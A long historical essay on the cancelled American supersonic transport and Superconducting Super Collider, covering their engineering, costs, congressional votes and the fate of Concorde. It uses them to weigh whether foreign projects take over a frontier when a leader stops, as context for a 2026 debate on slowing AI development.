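# Cancelled US Megaprojects and Whether Foreign Efforts Carried Their Frontier: the Supersonic Transport, the Super Collider and an AI Slowdown

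## The two cancelled projects and the question they raise about AI

In 1971, Congress stopped funding the American supersonic transport (SST), an airliner meant to cruise well above the speed of sound. In October 1993, it cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), a particle accelerator for physics research, with the tunnel partly dug. Both were very large US government projects, and each was the most ambitious of its kind in the world. In each case, a more modest foreign project went ahead.

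Boeing's design for the SST, the 2707, had over 230 seats and a cruise speed of nearly 1,800 miles per hour. No prototype had flown when funding ended. Two smaller, slower airliners were already flying by then. The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968 and the British-French Concorde on 2 March 1969, according to *Supersonic Cruise Technology*, a history published by NASA (McLean, 1985). Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. No airliner has yet cruised as fast as Boeing intended the 2707 to.

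The SSC would have collided protons at an energy of 40 tera-electronvolts (TeV) in an underground ring 87 km in circumference near Waxahachie, Texas. The government had spent about $2 billion on it when Congress cancelled it. Fourteen months later, the council of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, approved the Large Hadron Collider, or LHC (Evans and Bryant, 2008, *LHC Machine*). The LHC is 27 km in circumference, and its design energy is 14 TeV, a little over a third of the SSC's. Physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson there in 2012, and in 2026 the LHC still holds the record for collision energy.

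Both histories bear on whether other countries reach what a leading country gives up, how soon they do so, and whether its stopping speeds them up or slows them down.

### What people expect when a leader stops

A technology's *frontier* is the highest performance anyone has reached or is building towards. For airliners that means cruise speed with useful range and seating capacity, for colliders collision energy, and for AI the abilities of the strongest model. The *leader* is the country or organisation with the most ambitious project, and the *followers* are those behind it or working at a smaller scale.

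Many people expect a frontier to pass to the next in line. They reason that followers have their own engineers, budgets and motives, so the leader's exit takes nothing from them and removes their strongest competitor. American politicians reasoned this way about supersonic airliners well before the 1971 vote. In July 1960 a Senate subcommittee warned that American leadership in commercial aviation would "almost certainly be lost" unless the country kept developing Mach 3 technology and applied it to airliners. The subcommittee was trying to save a Mach 3 bomber, the B-70, so it had a reason to sound alarmed. But the worry continued after the bomber was gone. McLean reports that after the SST's cancellation, the Nixon administration and some members of Congress asked what would happen to the American aircraft industry if someone made Concorde or the Tu-144 profitable.

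The opposite expectation is that the frontier stands still, or even shrinks, once the leader leaves. The leader's work shows followers what is possible and which approaches fail, and fear of the leader gives their governments a reason to pay. Without the leader, each further step costs followers more, and their governments have less reason to fund it. For example, the US Department of Defense (DOD 2024) reports that the major research programmes on the effects of sonic booms disappeared after the SST was cancelled and Concorde was restricted to supersonic flight over oceans. This is one narrow field, and the restriction on Concorde was partly responsible.

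A leader can also discourage followers while its project is still running. In late 1964 the British government tried to leave the Concorde project, after the projected cost had doubled and the United States had announced a larger and faster airliner. Britain stayed because its treaty with France had no exit clause. A cancellation might therefore relieve pressure on a follower as easily as discourage it, and the general argument is not enough to determine which.

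The disagreement matters to the AI debate because most of the American case against slowing down rests on the first expectation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for a *slowdown*, a deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanted to give work on preventing risks time to keep up with what the models can do. He also set a limit on the slowdown, in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warning that if democracies slow by more than the lead American companies hold over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. If Chinese developers keep their speed whatever Americans do, a slowdown that sets American companies back seven months erases a seven-month lead.

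Opponents of a slowdown start from the same premise but conclude that there is no room for one. President Trump argued that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026), *AI slow down*, which cites Reuters. House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because the country would lose its competitive edge over China, according to Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, who put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". The article also argues that China could not keep up without American help.

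The most explicit argument that followers would slow too is *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk. It compares Chinese developers to cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy datasets months later at lower prices, and adopt methods that others have already shown to work. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow in this way. By those estimates, following cuts China's lag by about half. If American companies held each new model for six extra months before release, Chinese companies would have roughly six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

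These estimates are uncertain. The thirteen months come from the top American companies' advantage in computing power, about sixteen to one, and from how AI abilities have grown with computing power in the past. The estimated share that distillation wins back rests on evidence that ChinaTalk itself calls scarce. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the months matter less than either camp supposes, because the lasting American advantage is in computing power, which he puts at nine to one.

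The debate has moved on to law, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes principles for AI legislation. AI supplies almost no evidence on how followers respond, since the pauses of 2026 and other setbacks delayed OpenAI, by Parrack's account, by only weeks to months. The United States stopped the SST and the SSC for good, and the aftermath of both has had decades to unfold.

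### Speed, heat and the sonic boom

An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. Sound travels more slowly in cold air, so Mach 1 falls from about 760 miles per hour at sea level to about 660 at 36,000 feet. At cruising height, Concorde's Mach 2.05 was about 1,350 miles per hour, and the Boeing 2707's Mach 2.7 would have been nearly 1,800.

An airliner that cruises at Mach 2 avoids the hardest part of reaching Mach 2.7, which is the heat. Air heats the skin of a fast aircraft, and at Mach 2.7 the temperature reaches about 500°F (260°C). Concorde's airframe was nearly all aluminium, which cannot withstand that temperature, so Boeing needed titanium, a metal that aircraft builders knew much less about. McLean notes that heat expansion alone would have put the nose of the 2707 six inches further forward in cruise than on the ground.

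Both speeds produce a sonic boom. The boom continues for as long as the aircraft is supersonic, not only at the moment when it passes the speed of sound. The aircraft pushes air aside faster than the air can move out of the way, and the compressed air forms a cone that spreads outwards and backwards. The cone travels with the aircraft, and people on the ground hear the boom once, when the cone's edge passes over them. NASA's *Sonic Booms* (2003) gives a rule of thumb that the affected strip is about one mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude. An airliner at 50,000 feet would therefore affect a strip 50 miles wide, or some 100,000 square miles on a 2,000-mile flight over land. The boom is loudest directly under the path and fades towards the edges.

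Concorde's sonic boom at Mach 2 and 52,000 feet raised the air pressure on the ground by 1.94 pounds per square foot. That is less than a thousandth of normal atmospheric pressure and about the change a person feels when a lift goes down two or three floors, but people hear the boom because the pressure rises suddenly. NASA expects some public reaction to booms of about 1.5 pounds or more. Flying higher weakens the boom, and a larger, heavier aircraft strengthens it, but above Mach 1.3 extra speed changes it very little. An airliner slowed from Mach 2.7 to Mach 2 would therefore still have faced objections to flying over land.

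### Collision energy, luminosity and magnets

A proton collider drives two beams of protons, particles found in atomic nuclei, around a ring in opposite directions and makes the beams cross inside detectors. Some of the energy of a collision can turn into the mass of new particles, so a collider with more energy can produce heavier ones. One TeV is the energy an electron gains when accelerated through a trillion volts. The beams meet head on, so their energies add. Two 20 TeV beams give the SSC's 40 TeV, and two 7 TeV beams give the LHC's 14 TeV.

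Only part of that energy can go into making new particles. A proton consists of smaller particles, quarks and gluons, which physicists call *partons*, and the useful collisions happen between one parton from each proton. If the two partons carry fractions x₁ and x₂ of their protons' energy, the energy available is √(x₁x₂) times the full collision energy. If each parton carries a tenth, the available energy is 4 TeV in the SSC and 1.4 TeV in the LHC. Partons with a small share of the energy are much more common than those with a large share. Making a Higgs boson, at 0.125 TeV, requires shares of only about 1 per cent in the LHC and 0.3 per cent in the SSC.

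Since the interesting collisions are rare, the number of collisions matters as well. *Luminosity* measures how many a collider can supply per second in a given area. Evans and Bryant give the relation in its simplest form:

N = Lσ

Here N is the number of events of a given kind per second, L is the luminosity, and σ is the cross-section, an area that expresses how likely such an event is. The design luminosity of the LHC is 10³⁴ per square centimetre per second, ten times that of the SSC. For a process with a cross-section of 10⁻³⁶ square centimetres, the LHC would yield one event about every 100 seconds, and the SSC, if the cross-section were the same, one every 1,000 seconds. But the cross-sections for heavy particles grow with collision energy, which is why the SSC was designed for 40 TeV. A collider with less energy can make up only part of the difference with more collisions, because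 beyond a certain mass there are too few energetic partons for any practical luminosity to help.

The energy of a ring depends on its size and its magnets. As CERN's *How the LHC works* explains, a strong magnetic field guides the beams round the ring, and the more energy a proton has, the harder it is to bend. For protons at these energies the rule is simple:

energy per beam (TeV) ≈ 0.3 × magnetic field (tesla) × bending radius (km)

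The LHC reaches 7 TeV with 8.33-tesla magnets and a bending radius of 2.8 km. Ordinary electromagnets with iron cores cannot produce a field that strong. Brüning (2025), a CERN physicist, notes in a lecture on accelerators that iron saturates at about 2 tesla. Copper coils cannot carry the current needed for 8.3 tesla. The LHC uses superconducting cable, which has no electrical resistance at very low temperatures, and cools it with liquid helium to 1.9 degrees above absolute zero. With 2-tesla magnets, reaching 7 TeV would take a ring of about 110 km.

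The rule also explains why the SSC had to be so large and why the LHC could not match its energy. The SSC's ring, more than three times as long as the LHC's, could have held 20 TeV per beam with a somewhat weaker field. Holding that energy in CERN's 27 km tunnel would take magnets with a field of nearly 24 tesla.

### Four tests

The *cancelled specification* is the performance the abandoned project was designed to reach, which was Mach 2.7 with over 230 seats for the SST and 40 TeV for the SSC. Asking the same four questions about both projects helps to show whether the frontier passed to others.

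1. **Did the foreign project begin before the cancellation?** If it did, its existence cannot be a response to the gap the Americans left. Britain and France signed the Concorde agreement on 29 November 1962, half a year before President Kennedy even announced the SST. The LHC is less clear-cut, since the formal approval came after the SSC's end but the design work began years earlier. Both dates count, the start of serious study and the commitment of money.

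2. **Did it reach the cancelled specification?** If someone else reaches it, they have *carried* the frontier; if they reach some of it, the frontier is *partly carried*. The part they do not reach is the *shortfall*. For Concorde the shortfall includes seats as well as speed, since it took only 90 to 100 passengers across the Atlantic. For the LHC it is 26 TeV of collision energy on paper, though the higher luminosity makes the loss to physics smaller than that number suggests.

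3. **How many years later?** The *lag* is the time by which a follower reaches a given performance later than the leader did or would have. With a cancelled project, "would have" depends on a *counterfactual*, a judgement of what would have happened without the cancellation, and official timetables are a poor guide to it. The Federal Aviation Agency's plan of 1963 had the SST carrying passengers in the summer of 1970; in the spring of 1971 Boeing had yet to fly a prototype. Concorde's own passenger service slipped from 1971 to 1976. Measured against original timetables, almost any lag comes out too long.

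4. **What did the cancellation do to the follower's money and political support?** A follower can gain customers, partners or staff from the leader's exit, or it can lose the rival that justified its budget. The order of events is weak evidence here. That CERN's council approved the LHC fourteen months after the SSC's end is compatible with the cancellation having helped, hindered or made no difference, and only budgets, and what ministers and project leaders argued at the time, can separate those possibilities.

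## The American supersonic airliner, from its launch to the 1971 vote

The American SST was the most ambitious of the three supersonic airliner projects of the 1960s and the last to start. Britain and France each began a programme in 1959 (Bell, 1974, *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*). Both countries had watched American manufacturers take over the market for jet airliners. Britain's Comet entered service in 1952, six years before Boeing's 707, but it suffered a series of crashes, and the 707 was flying by the time the Comet's makers had corrected the faults. An airliner more than twice as fast as the 707 offered both countries a second chance. They merged their programmes into Concorde in November 1962. McLean also dates the announcement of the Soviet programme, which produced the Tu-144, to 1962.

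American officials had been studying a supersonic airliner over the same years. The Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) set up a study group in 1959, and Congress voted $11 million for research in 1961 and $20 million in 1962. In 1960 the aircraft maker Convair offered to turn a dozen of its B-58 bombers into small interim airliners with a top speed of Mach 2.4, which would have given the United States years of supersonic experience before anyone else. The government did not take up the offer.

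On 4 June 1963 Pan American World Airways took options on six Concordes, and the next day President Kennedy announced that the United States would develop a better supersonic airliner than any other country's. He acknowledged that competition from across the Atlantic had spurred the decision. In private, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*, he said of the French president, "We'll beat that bastard de Gaulle". His officials denied that Pan Am's move had prompted the announcement, and a committee under Vice-President Johnson had sent Kennedy its recommendations a few days earlier. It seems fair to conclude, as Bell does, that the Americans would probably have built an SST at some point and that Concorde made them start sooner.

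Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *The Supersonic Transport*, compare the development of supersonic airliners to an arms race. American dominance in ordinary jets led the Europeans to plan a faster aircraft, which led the Americans to plan one faster still. Officials went ahead although they knew the commercial case was weak. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy used in his proposal to Congress, had concluded that there was no economic justification for an SST programme. Kennedy named three grounds for redirecting or ending the project: insurmountable technical problems, poor economics, and sonic booms that disturbed the public too much.

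By 1964 the United States had given up on beating Concorde to market. According to a State Department memorandum from that March, in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, it was dangerous to compress the American schedule to match Concorde's. The reasoning was that a superior aircraft could arrive two or three years later and still win most of the world market, as the 707 had done after the Comet. The American SST therefore had to outperform Concorde by a wide margin, and that requirement caused most of its technical problems.

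### Titanium, the swing-wing and the engine

The heat that rules out aluminium at Mach 2.7 rises with the square of the speed. Where air comes to rest against the nose of an aircraft, its temperature is

T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M is the Mach number. At cruising height T is about 217 kelvin, or −56°C. Concorde's Mach 2.05 gives about 126°C, Mach 2.7 gives 260°C and Mach 3 gives about 335°C. Bell puts the limit for aluminium aircraft at 1,450 miles per hour, just above Mach 2, so the Concorde designers had chosen nearly the highest speed that a familiar metal allowed. Titanium could take the heat, but it was much harder to work and far more expensive. A steelmaker promoting a rival alloy in 1957 put titanium alloy products at $30,000 a ton, against little more than $2,000 for its own.

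Cruising at Mach 2.7 instead of Concorde's Mach 2.05 saves a little under 40 minutes on a 3,500-mile ocean crossing. Concorde already saved more than three and a half hours compared with an ordinary jet. The Boeing aircraft's larger capacity mattered more to the commercial case. Bell gives it 298 seats, against 128 for Concorde as its designers then planned it.

Boeing won the airframe contract on 31 December 1966 with a *swing-wing*, a wing that pivots in flight. A thin, sharply swept-back wing suits Mach 2.7 but gives poor lift at low speed, so the aircraft needs more power and makes more noise at take-off. Boeing's wing would have pointed outwards for take-off and landing and folded back for the cruise. Lockheed, the losing bidder, had proposed a fixed wing and a speed of Mach 3.

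Boeing gave up its swing-wing design because the wing pivots made the aircraft too heavy. Each pivot had to be large and heavy to carry the load of a whole wing, and the extra weight required more thrust and fuel, which added still more weight. The estimated weight rose from 450,000 pounds to 675,000 by 1967, according to an Aviation History article on HistoryNet. That increase was nearly four times the weight of 298 passengers and their luggage, about 60,000 pounds. Boeing's engineers cut as much as 50,000 pounds, but the aircraft was still too heavy. In April 1968 Boeing asked the FAA for permission to change to a fixed wing, and the new shape looked much like Lockheed's losing design.

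Primack and von Hippel write that the FAA then had to choose between a less economical aircraft of the original size, a larger one with a louder boom, and cancellation. It chose the larger aircraft, and the design weight reached 750,000 pounds, as much as a Boeing 747 and more than twice the 350,000 pounds in Kennedy's proposal. An unnamed official told the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

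The engine, General Electric's GE4, was a technical success. Rick Kennedy (2019), in *The Greatest Program That Never Was*, a history published by General Electric, reports that it produced 69,900 pounds of thrust in ground tests, making it the most powerful turbojet in the world. General Electric had developed it from the engine of the XB-70, an experimental bomber that reached Mach 3 in 1965. Air flowing through passages drilled along the turbine blades kept them from failing in gas at 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit. An *afterburner*, which burned more fuel in the exhaust for extra thrust at take-off and during acceleration, made the engine extremely loud. General Electric had won the contract over Pratt & Whitney, which had offered a quieter engine.

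Seat counts differ by version and source. Rick Kennedy gives 350 for the swing-wing aircraft, newspapers in 1971 wrote of 300, and the later fixed-wing design had just over 230. Twenty-six airlines had reserved 122 places in the delivery queue. There was no production aircraft to order, though accounts of the project often call these reservations orders. Boeing had forecast sales of 700 by 1990.

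### Who paid, and how much

In 1963 President Kennedy asked manufacturers to pay 25 per cent of the development cost and capped the government's share at $750 million. But by the time of the prototype contracts the government was paying 90 per cent, and by March 1971 it had spent $864 million, according to a Reuter dispatch in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. William Magruder, who ran the programme for the government, put the total at about $1,100 million once the government had settled the remaining contracts.

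The government expected to recover its money through royalties on each aircraft sold. The Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade body, claimed in a February 1971 pamphlet that 300 sales would repay the public investment and 500 would bring a profit of about $1 billion. But Representative Brooks told the House that Boeing owed royalties only on an aircraft that met certain criteria, such as titanium construction and a cruising speed of at least Mach 2.2 (Congressional Record, 1971). If the airlines and Boeing settled on a slower aluminium airliner, the government would receive no royalties.

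The association also argued that stopping was pointless, because cancelling the two prototypes would cost nearly as much as the $300 million or so needed to finish and test them. Reuter's figures do not support this. Congress had refused $134 million for the rest of the financial year, and the programme needed another $350 million after that. Finishing would therefore have cost about $480 million, while Magruder's total implies about $240 million for stopping. Even if completed, the prototypes would not have been airliners ready for sale.

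### Eight booms a day over Oklahoma City

The government had good evidence on the sonic boom by 1964. Kennedy's proposal to Congress had limited the rise in air pressure on the ground to less than 2 pounds per square foot during acceleration and less than 1.5 in cruise. It described a boom of 1 pound as acceptable to the public and compared one of 2.5 to thunder or an explosion close by.

To test how well people would tolerate sonic booms, the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to eight a day for five months, about 1,200 in all. The booms averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot, within the limit proposed for cruise. According to Primack and von Hippel, about 300,000 people lived under them. More than 15,000 complained, and almost 5,000 filed claims for broken glass and plaster, on which the government paid out $218,000. At the end, 73 per cent of residents polled said they could learn to live with booms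 of that strength.

Supporters could point out that nearly three-quarters of the city was willing to adapt, but more than a quarter was still unwilling after five months of booms. The test booms were also weaker than those of the enlarged Boeing design, which would have produced about 2 pounds per square foot in cruise and 3.5 while accelerating. Damage payments were small, about $44 for each claim filed, but an airline network would have continued indefinitely to spread booms over a strip tens of miles wide along every overland route.

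The FAA learned little from the test. Its SST director, General Jewell Maxwell, said in 1968 that people would come to accept the boom, and the agency still assumed supersonic flight over land in many of its market forecasts. William Shurcliff, a physics administrator who campaigned in his spare time, did more to change minds.

Shurcliff helped to administer an electron accelerator that Harvard and MIT ran together. In March 1967 he and the Harvard biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which grew to about 4,000 members. He ran it from his home on evenings and weekends, and newspapers widely reprinted the maps he drew of the "bang zones" under likely routes. By 1969 the Nixon administration had promised that the SST would not fly supersonically over the United States. That promise removed the overland routes that the FAA's forecasts had partly relied on.

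### The arguments in Congress

President Nixon ordered two reviews of the programme when he took office in 1969, and both were unfavourable. A panel of outside experts led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended that the government end the contracts, but the White House kept its report secret until long after the project was cancelled. Nixon announced in September 1969 that he would continue the programme because he wanted the United States "to continue to lead the world in air transport". The debate then moved to Congress.

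Supporters measured an airliner's value by its productivity, defined as seats multiplied by speed. On that measure the Aerospace Industries Association rated the Boeing aircraft at three times Concorde and twice the 747. The arithmetic is right, but the measure leaves out what each seat costs to fly. Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked on transport policy as a White House fellow, testified that the SST would burn 0.33 pounds of fuel per seat-mile, about twice as much as the 747. It would have had a shorter range and almost no room for cargo, and it would have needed as long as any other jet to load, unload and refuel. Fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, published statements against the project on economic grounds.

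Airport noise damaged the programme as much as the sonic boom did. Garwin told Congress that one SST would make as much noise on take-off as 50 jumbo jets. He was comparing 125 with 108 on a decibel scale adjusted for how people perceive aircraft noise, and a difference of 17 decibels is about 50 times the sound power. The manufacturers answered that the SST would be quieter than existing jets on the climb and the approach, and that they now had designs that would keep noise beside the runway within the limits for new subsonic jets. These designs were still on paper when Congress voted.

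Much less was known about how the airliners would affect the upper atmosphere. In May 1970 Russell Train, chairman of the government's own Council on Environmental Quality, testified that 500 supersonic airliners could over some years raise the water content of the air at their cruising height by 50 to 100 per cent. The extra water might warm the surface and destroy some of the ozone that shields it from ultraviolet light. The manufacturers replied that 1,600 flights a day would release only as much water as one large thunderstorm, of which the world has thousands daily. But storms release most of their water low down, where it soon falls as rain. Bell notes that the stratosphere, where an SST cruises, has little vertical mixing, so exhaust would stay there for up to several years and build up.

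Neither side had the chemistry right. Three years after the vote, Primack and von Hippel reported that water vapour now looked less important than Train had feared and that nitrogen oxides from the engines might be much more serious. Train had stressed the wrong exhaust gas, but he had therefore been right to ask for research before any country built a large fleet. Nixon answered, in his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, by pledging not to allow production until all environmental concerns had been satisfied. That was reasonable for prototypes, but he was also asking Congress to pay for an aircraft that might never be allowed to enter service.

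The promise of jobs was attractive at a time when the aerospace industry had shed nearly 400,000 people in two years. The association promised 150,000 jobs, 50,000 of them direct. The Transportation Department sent each member of Congress a map of the subcontracts his state could expect. George Eads, a young Princeton economist, then drew a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes for the SST than they received in contracts.

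#### Falling behind Concorde and the Tu-144

The argument that other countries would take the market kept the project going through most of the 1960s. The association estimated that not building the airliner would cost the country $22 billion over 12 years, made up of $10 billion in lost export sales and $12 billion that American airlines would spend on foreign supersonic airliners. Senator Barry Goldwater predicted that within ten years the United States would no longer lead the world in building airframes.

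The $12 billion estimate depended on American airlines buying Concordes or Tu-144s in large numbers. In 1969, Nixon's own balance-of-payments panel had found Concorde's viability "very much in doubt" because of its noise and high operating cost per seat-mile, and concluded that the foreign threat was not materialising. Supporters could answer that a larger and faster aircraft would do better than Concorde, and the association expected the Boeing to win $20 billion of a $25 billion market. That argument supports the export forecast but does not show that imports would be large. If Concorde was a poor aircraft, American airlines would buy few of them even without a Boeing alternative.

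Eads cited the jet airliner as a precedent. After the Second World War the British government paid for the Comet, and American manufacturers asked Congress to finance a jet airliner in reply. Congress did not, and the industry took the market anyway with the 707. The association had a fair objection, since military bomber and tanker programmes had paid for much of the 707's technology, and no military programme in 1971 was going to do the same for an SST. The precedent showed that a late start need not be fatal, but not that private industry could catch up without public money.

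Goldwater was wrong about airframes. American Heritage's *A couple of big mistakes in developing our own SST* notes that Pan Am and TWA dropped their Concorde options in 1973, and Boeing went on to dominate with subsonic aircraft. Najeeb Halaby, who headed the FAA when Kennedy launched the project, later judged that an American SST would have been a financial disaster for the manufacturer, the government and the airlines.

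### The votes

In December 1969 the SST still looked safe in the Senate, where its most persistent opponent, William Proxmire of Wisconsin, found only 22 votes to remove its funding. Its protectors included both senators from Washington State, Boeing's home, whose positions let them help or punish colleagues. One of them, Warren Magnuson, had joked after an earlier vote that he could have had half of Proxmire's supporters if he had needed them. A year later such pressure no longer worked. Environmental groups had made the SST an issue in the 1970 elections, and opponents had used it against senators who had voted for it. The totals below come from Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls, and from contemporary accounts.

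| Date | Chamber | Motion | For–against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1969 | Senate | Strike SST funds | 22–58 | Voteview |
| May 1970 | House | Approve SST funds | 176–172 | Primack and von Hippel |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | Strike $289.9 million | 52–41 | Voteview |
| 18 March 1971 | House | End funding | 215–204 | Papers Past |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | Restore funds | 46–51 | Voteview |
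| 12 May 1971 | House | Continue funding | 201–195 | Voteview |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | Strike $85.3 million | 58–37 | Voteview |

The project survived the Senate's vote against it in December 1970 because the House had approved the money. Negotiators from the two chambers kept the SST in the bill, but the Senate rejected their version on 29 December, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023). Congress compromised by funding the programme until the end of March 1971 and agreeing to vote on it separately before then.

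The House voted against funding the aircraft on 18 March. In the Senate, supporters counted 47 votes for, 49 against and two undecided Republicans, Margaret Chase Smith of Maine and John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky. If both voted yes, Vice-President Agnew was ready to break the tie. According to Time's *How the SST Died*, Nixon telephoned Cooper to plead for his vote. Both senators voted no, and the motion to restore the money failed by 46 to 51.

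In May the House reversed itself and voted narrowly to continue the program. The Senate then refused for the last time, 58 to 37, a count that Voteview takes from the Congressional Record and that Reuter reported the next day in The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971). Some later accounts, including HistoryNet's, wrongly give 58 to 39. The Senate's next vote, on paying the contractors for termination, was 92 to 3, which also adds up to 95 senators.

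Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress, especially those who had switched sides, and concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental case alone could have stopped the SST. People's recollections of their motives three years later are not very reliable, but Primack and von Hippel reach a similar view from the hearings. They argue that the environment made the SST a national issue, but that members withdrew their support mainly because they preferred to spend the money on other things. Concorde and the Tu-144 had both been flying for two years by the 1971 vote, so Congress knew that it was leaving supersonic airliners to foreign builders.

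### The rescue attempts and the Japanese offer

Magruder had six days between the March vote and the date the funding ran out. He asked a committee of California and New York banks for private finance, but by 26 March his deputy had said the government was no longer negotiating with any bank. Boeing announced about 7,000 lay-offs and General Electric about 1,600. Some estimates of lay-offs across all the contractors reached 13,000.

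Soon after the Senate vote, the television network ABC reported that Japanese industry had offered $1 billion for the entire project and that American aviation companies were trying to form a consortium to prevent the sale. If the report had been true, a foreign buyer would have acquired the abandoned design, along with its tooling and test results, and could have tried to continue the American work directly.

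There is no good evidence that anyone made such an offer. Officials in Tokyo denied it and nobody in Washington confirmed it. In The Press' *Bid to save aviation jobs* (1971), another Reuter dispatch, Japan Aircraft, Kawasaki Heavy Industries and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries all said they had no plans to buy the rights, and Boeing said it had had no contact with them. The White House press secretary said no outsider had made an offer. The State Department confirmed only that a trading company, Ataka, had sent an inquiry expressing interest.

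The rumoured price also varied. The same dispatch mentions talk of a Japanese bid at "10 cents on the dollar" for the mock-ups, tools, blueprints and construction rights, which would be less than $90 million based on the $864 million spent. Perhaps someone confused the cost of the project with the price of its remains, though no source confirms this. By 5 April the trade magazine Aviation Week was reporting that the "wildfire of rumors" about large sums of money was dying down (*April 5, 1971*).

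The revival in May failed because of the manufacturers' terms as well as the Senate. According to Rick Kennedy, Boeing and General Electric would not start again until the government had repaid their termination costs, and General Electric wanted it to bear the whole cost of the new project instead of 90 per cent. Interest in Congress faded once the companies held to these terms. In July the House voted 307 to 99 to accept the Senate's provision of termination funds, according to Voteview. Boeing sold its full-size mock-up to an amusement park operator, who hauled it to Florida, according to HistoryLink.

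## Concorde and the Tu-144 after the American withdrawal

The Tu-144 passed Mach 2 in May 1970 and Concorde did so that November, both before Congress stopped funding the Boeing 2707. That decision could still affect how many aircraft the British, French and Soviet governments paid for, who bought them, and where other countries let them fly.

Only Concorde had serious prospects of foreign sales. By 1967 sixteen airlines had taken 74 options on it, according to Owen's *Concorde* (2002). These options were no firmer than the reservations for the Boeing, and Sir George Edwards, who ran the British Aircraft Corporation, called them "phoney orders". Several of the airlines, including Pan Am and TWA, had also reserved Boeings. After March 1971 Concorde was the only Western supersonic airliner left for them to buy.

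### How London and Paris took the vote

For years, the British government had been looking for a way to withdraw from Concorde. Sir Philip Jones, a civil servant on the project from 1967 to 1973, told the seminar that ministers considered cancelling it every three to six months. The 1962 treaty with France was still the obstacle.

The negotiators had deliberately left an exit clause out of the treaty. Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who did most of the work on it, told an aide that on something so large "you cannot start out on the assumption that you are going to stop". Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, had heard a different reason, that the French usually backed out of such projects. But in 1964 the British wanted to leave, and the government's lawyers advised that France would win a case at the International Court in The Hague, with damages of perhaps £200 million. France could then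 have finished the aircraft and taken the credit while Britain paid half the bill. Roy Jenkins, the minister who dealt with Paris that winter, later heard from senior people that the French had been about to give in, but he could not confirm it.

In 1968 the British and French governments agreed on what would count as a fundamental change of circumstances that would let them stop Concorde together. It was not until early 1974, after the airlines had dropped out, that their officials concluded such a change had taken place. They had not done so when the American project ended.

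The little direct evidence from the spring of 1971 suggests that the British government was thinking more about France than about the United States. On 22 March, between the House and Senate votes, *Reservations on Concorde* (The Press, 1971) relayed an article saying that the government had put off its decision on Concorde until the summer. Britain was negotiating to join the Common Market, and a promise to continue would have thrown away "a valuable bargaining counter" with the French. Meanwhile, the aircraft was costing £1 million a week. This account is second-hand, but it fits how ministers had treated Concorde since 1964.

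American arguments about the environment may have had some effect in Britain. The Central Policy Review Staff, a small team that advised the Cabinet, already had a file on Concorde in February. Its *Pollution aspects of operating the Concorde* (The National Archives, 1971) begins on 18 March, the day of the House vote, though that may be a coincidence. A month after the Senate vote, Robert Adley, a Conservative MP from Bristol, where the British assembled their Concordes, urged the aviation minister not to let the same thing happen in Britain. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, he said the Americans had decided on the basis of a "complete lack of any realistic information".

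Ministers' public statements are a poor guide to what they believed. The Independent's *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde* reports that Benn, twice the minister responsible for the project, proposed that the government keep up a show of enthusiasm unless and until it cancelled the aircraft. Spending is a better guide, and its rise shows that the American vote did not frighten either government into stopping. In April 1972 the governments confirmed production of 16 aircraft, and in July the British state airline BOAC, later part of British Airways, ordered five and Air France four. In December the British government raised its production loan from £125 million to £350 million.

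Jones recalled that during his years on the project, French officials still forecast 150 to 200 Concorde sales, while the British expected 50 at most.

### The airlines drop their options

Pan Am cancelled its options on the night of 31 January 1973, and TWA followed two hours later. American Airlines and Japan Airlines withdrew within days. Henri Perrier, who worked on Concorde's flight tests for its French manufacturer, told the seminar that this ended all discussions with major airlines other than the two national carriers.

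Derek John, who was selling Concorde for the British Aircraft Corporation, blamed the delays for lost sales. In 1970 he was promising airlines a certificate of airworthiness in 1971 or 1972, and every six months he had to give them a later date. He thought several airlines had been serious until about 1972, and that 50 or 60 sales had been possible. As marketing director he had reason to blame the engineers' timetable, but other witnesses partly agreed. Christopher Benjamin, an official on the project, pointed out that Concorde arrived just after most airlines had committed to the Boeing 747, and he wondered whether Britain's constant reviews had held it up. Pan Am was also short of money after buying 747s.

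The 747 had also undermined Concorde's sales case. Peter Champion, who forecast costs for the British manufacturer, said the planners had expected Concorde to compete at fares about 20 per cent above normal. They had compared it with the jets of the early 1960s, but when it entered service it faced aircraft that were much cheaper to run.

Champion's point helps explain why Concorde gained no customers from the loss of its American rival. Pan Am and TWA no longer had a bigger, faster Boeing to wait for, so they had to choose between Concorde and no supersonic airliner at all. They turned Concorde down 22 months after the Senate vote.

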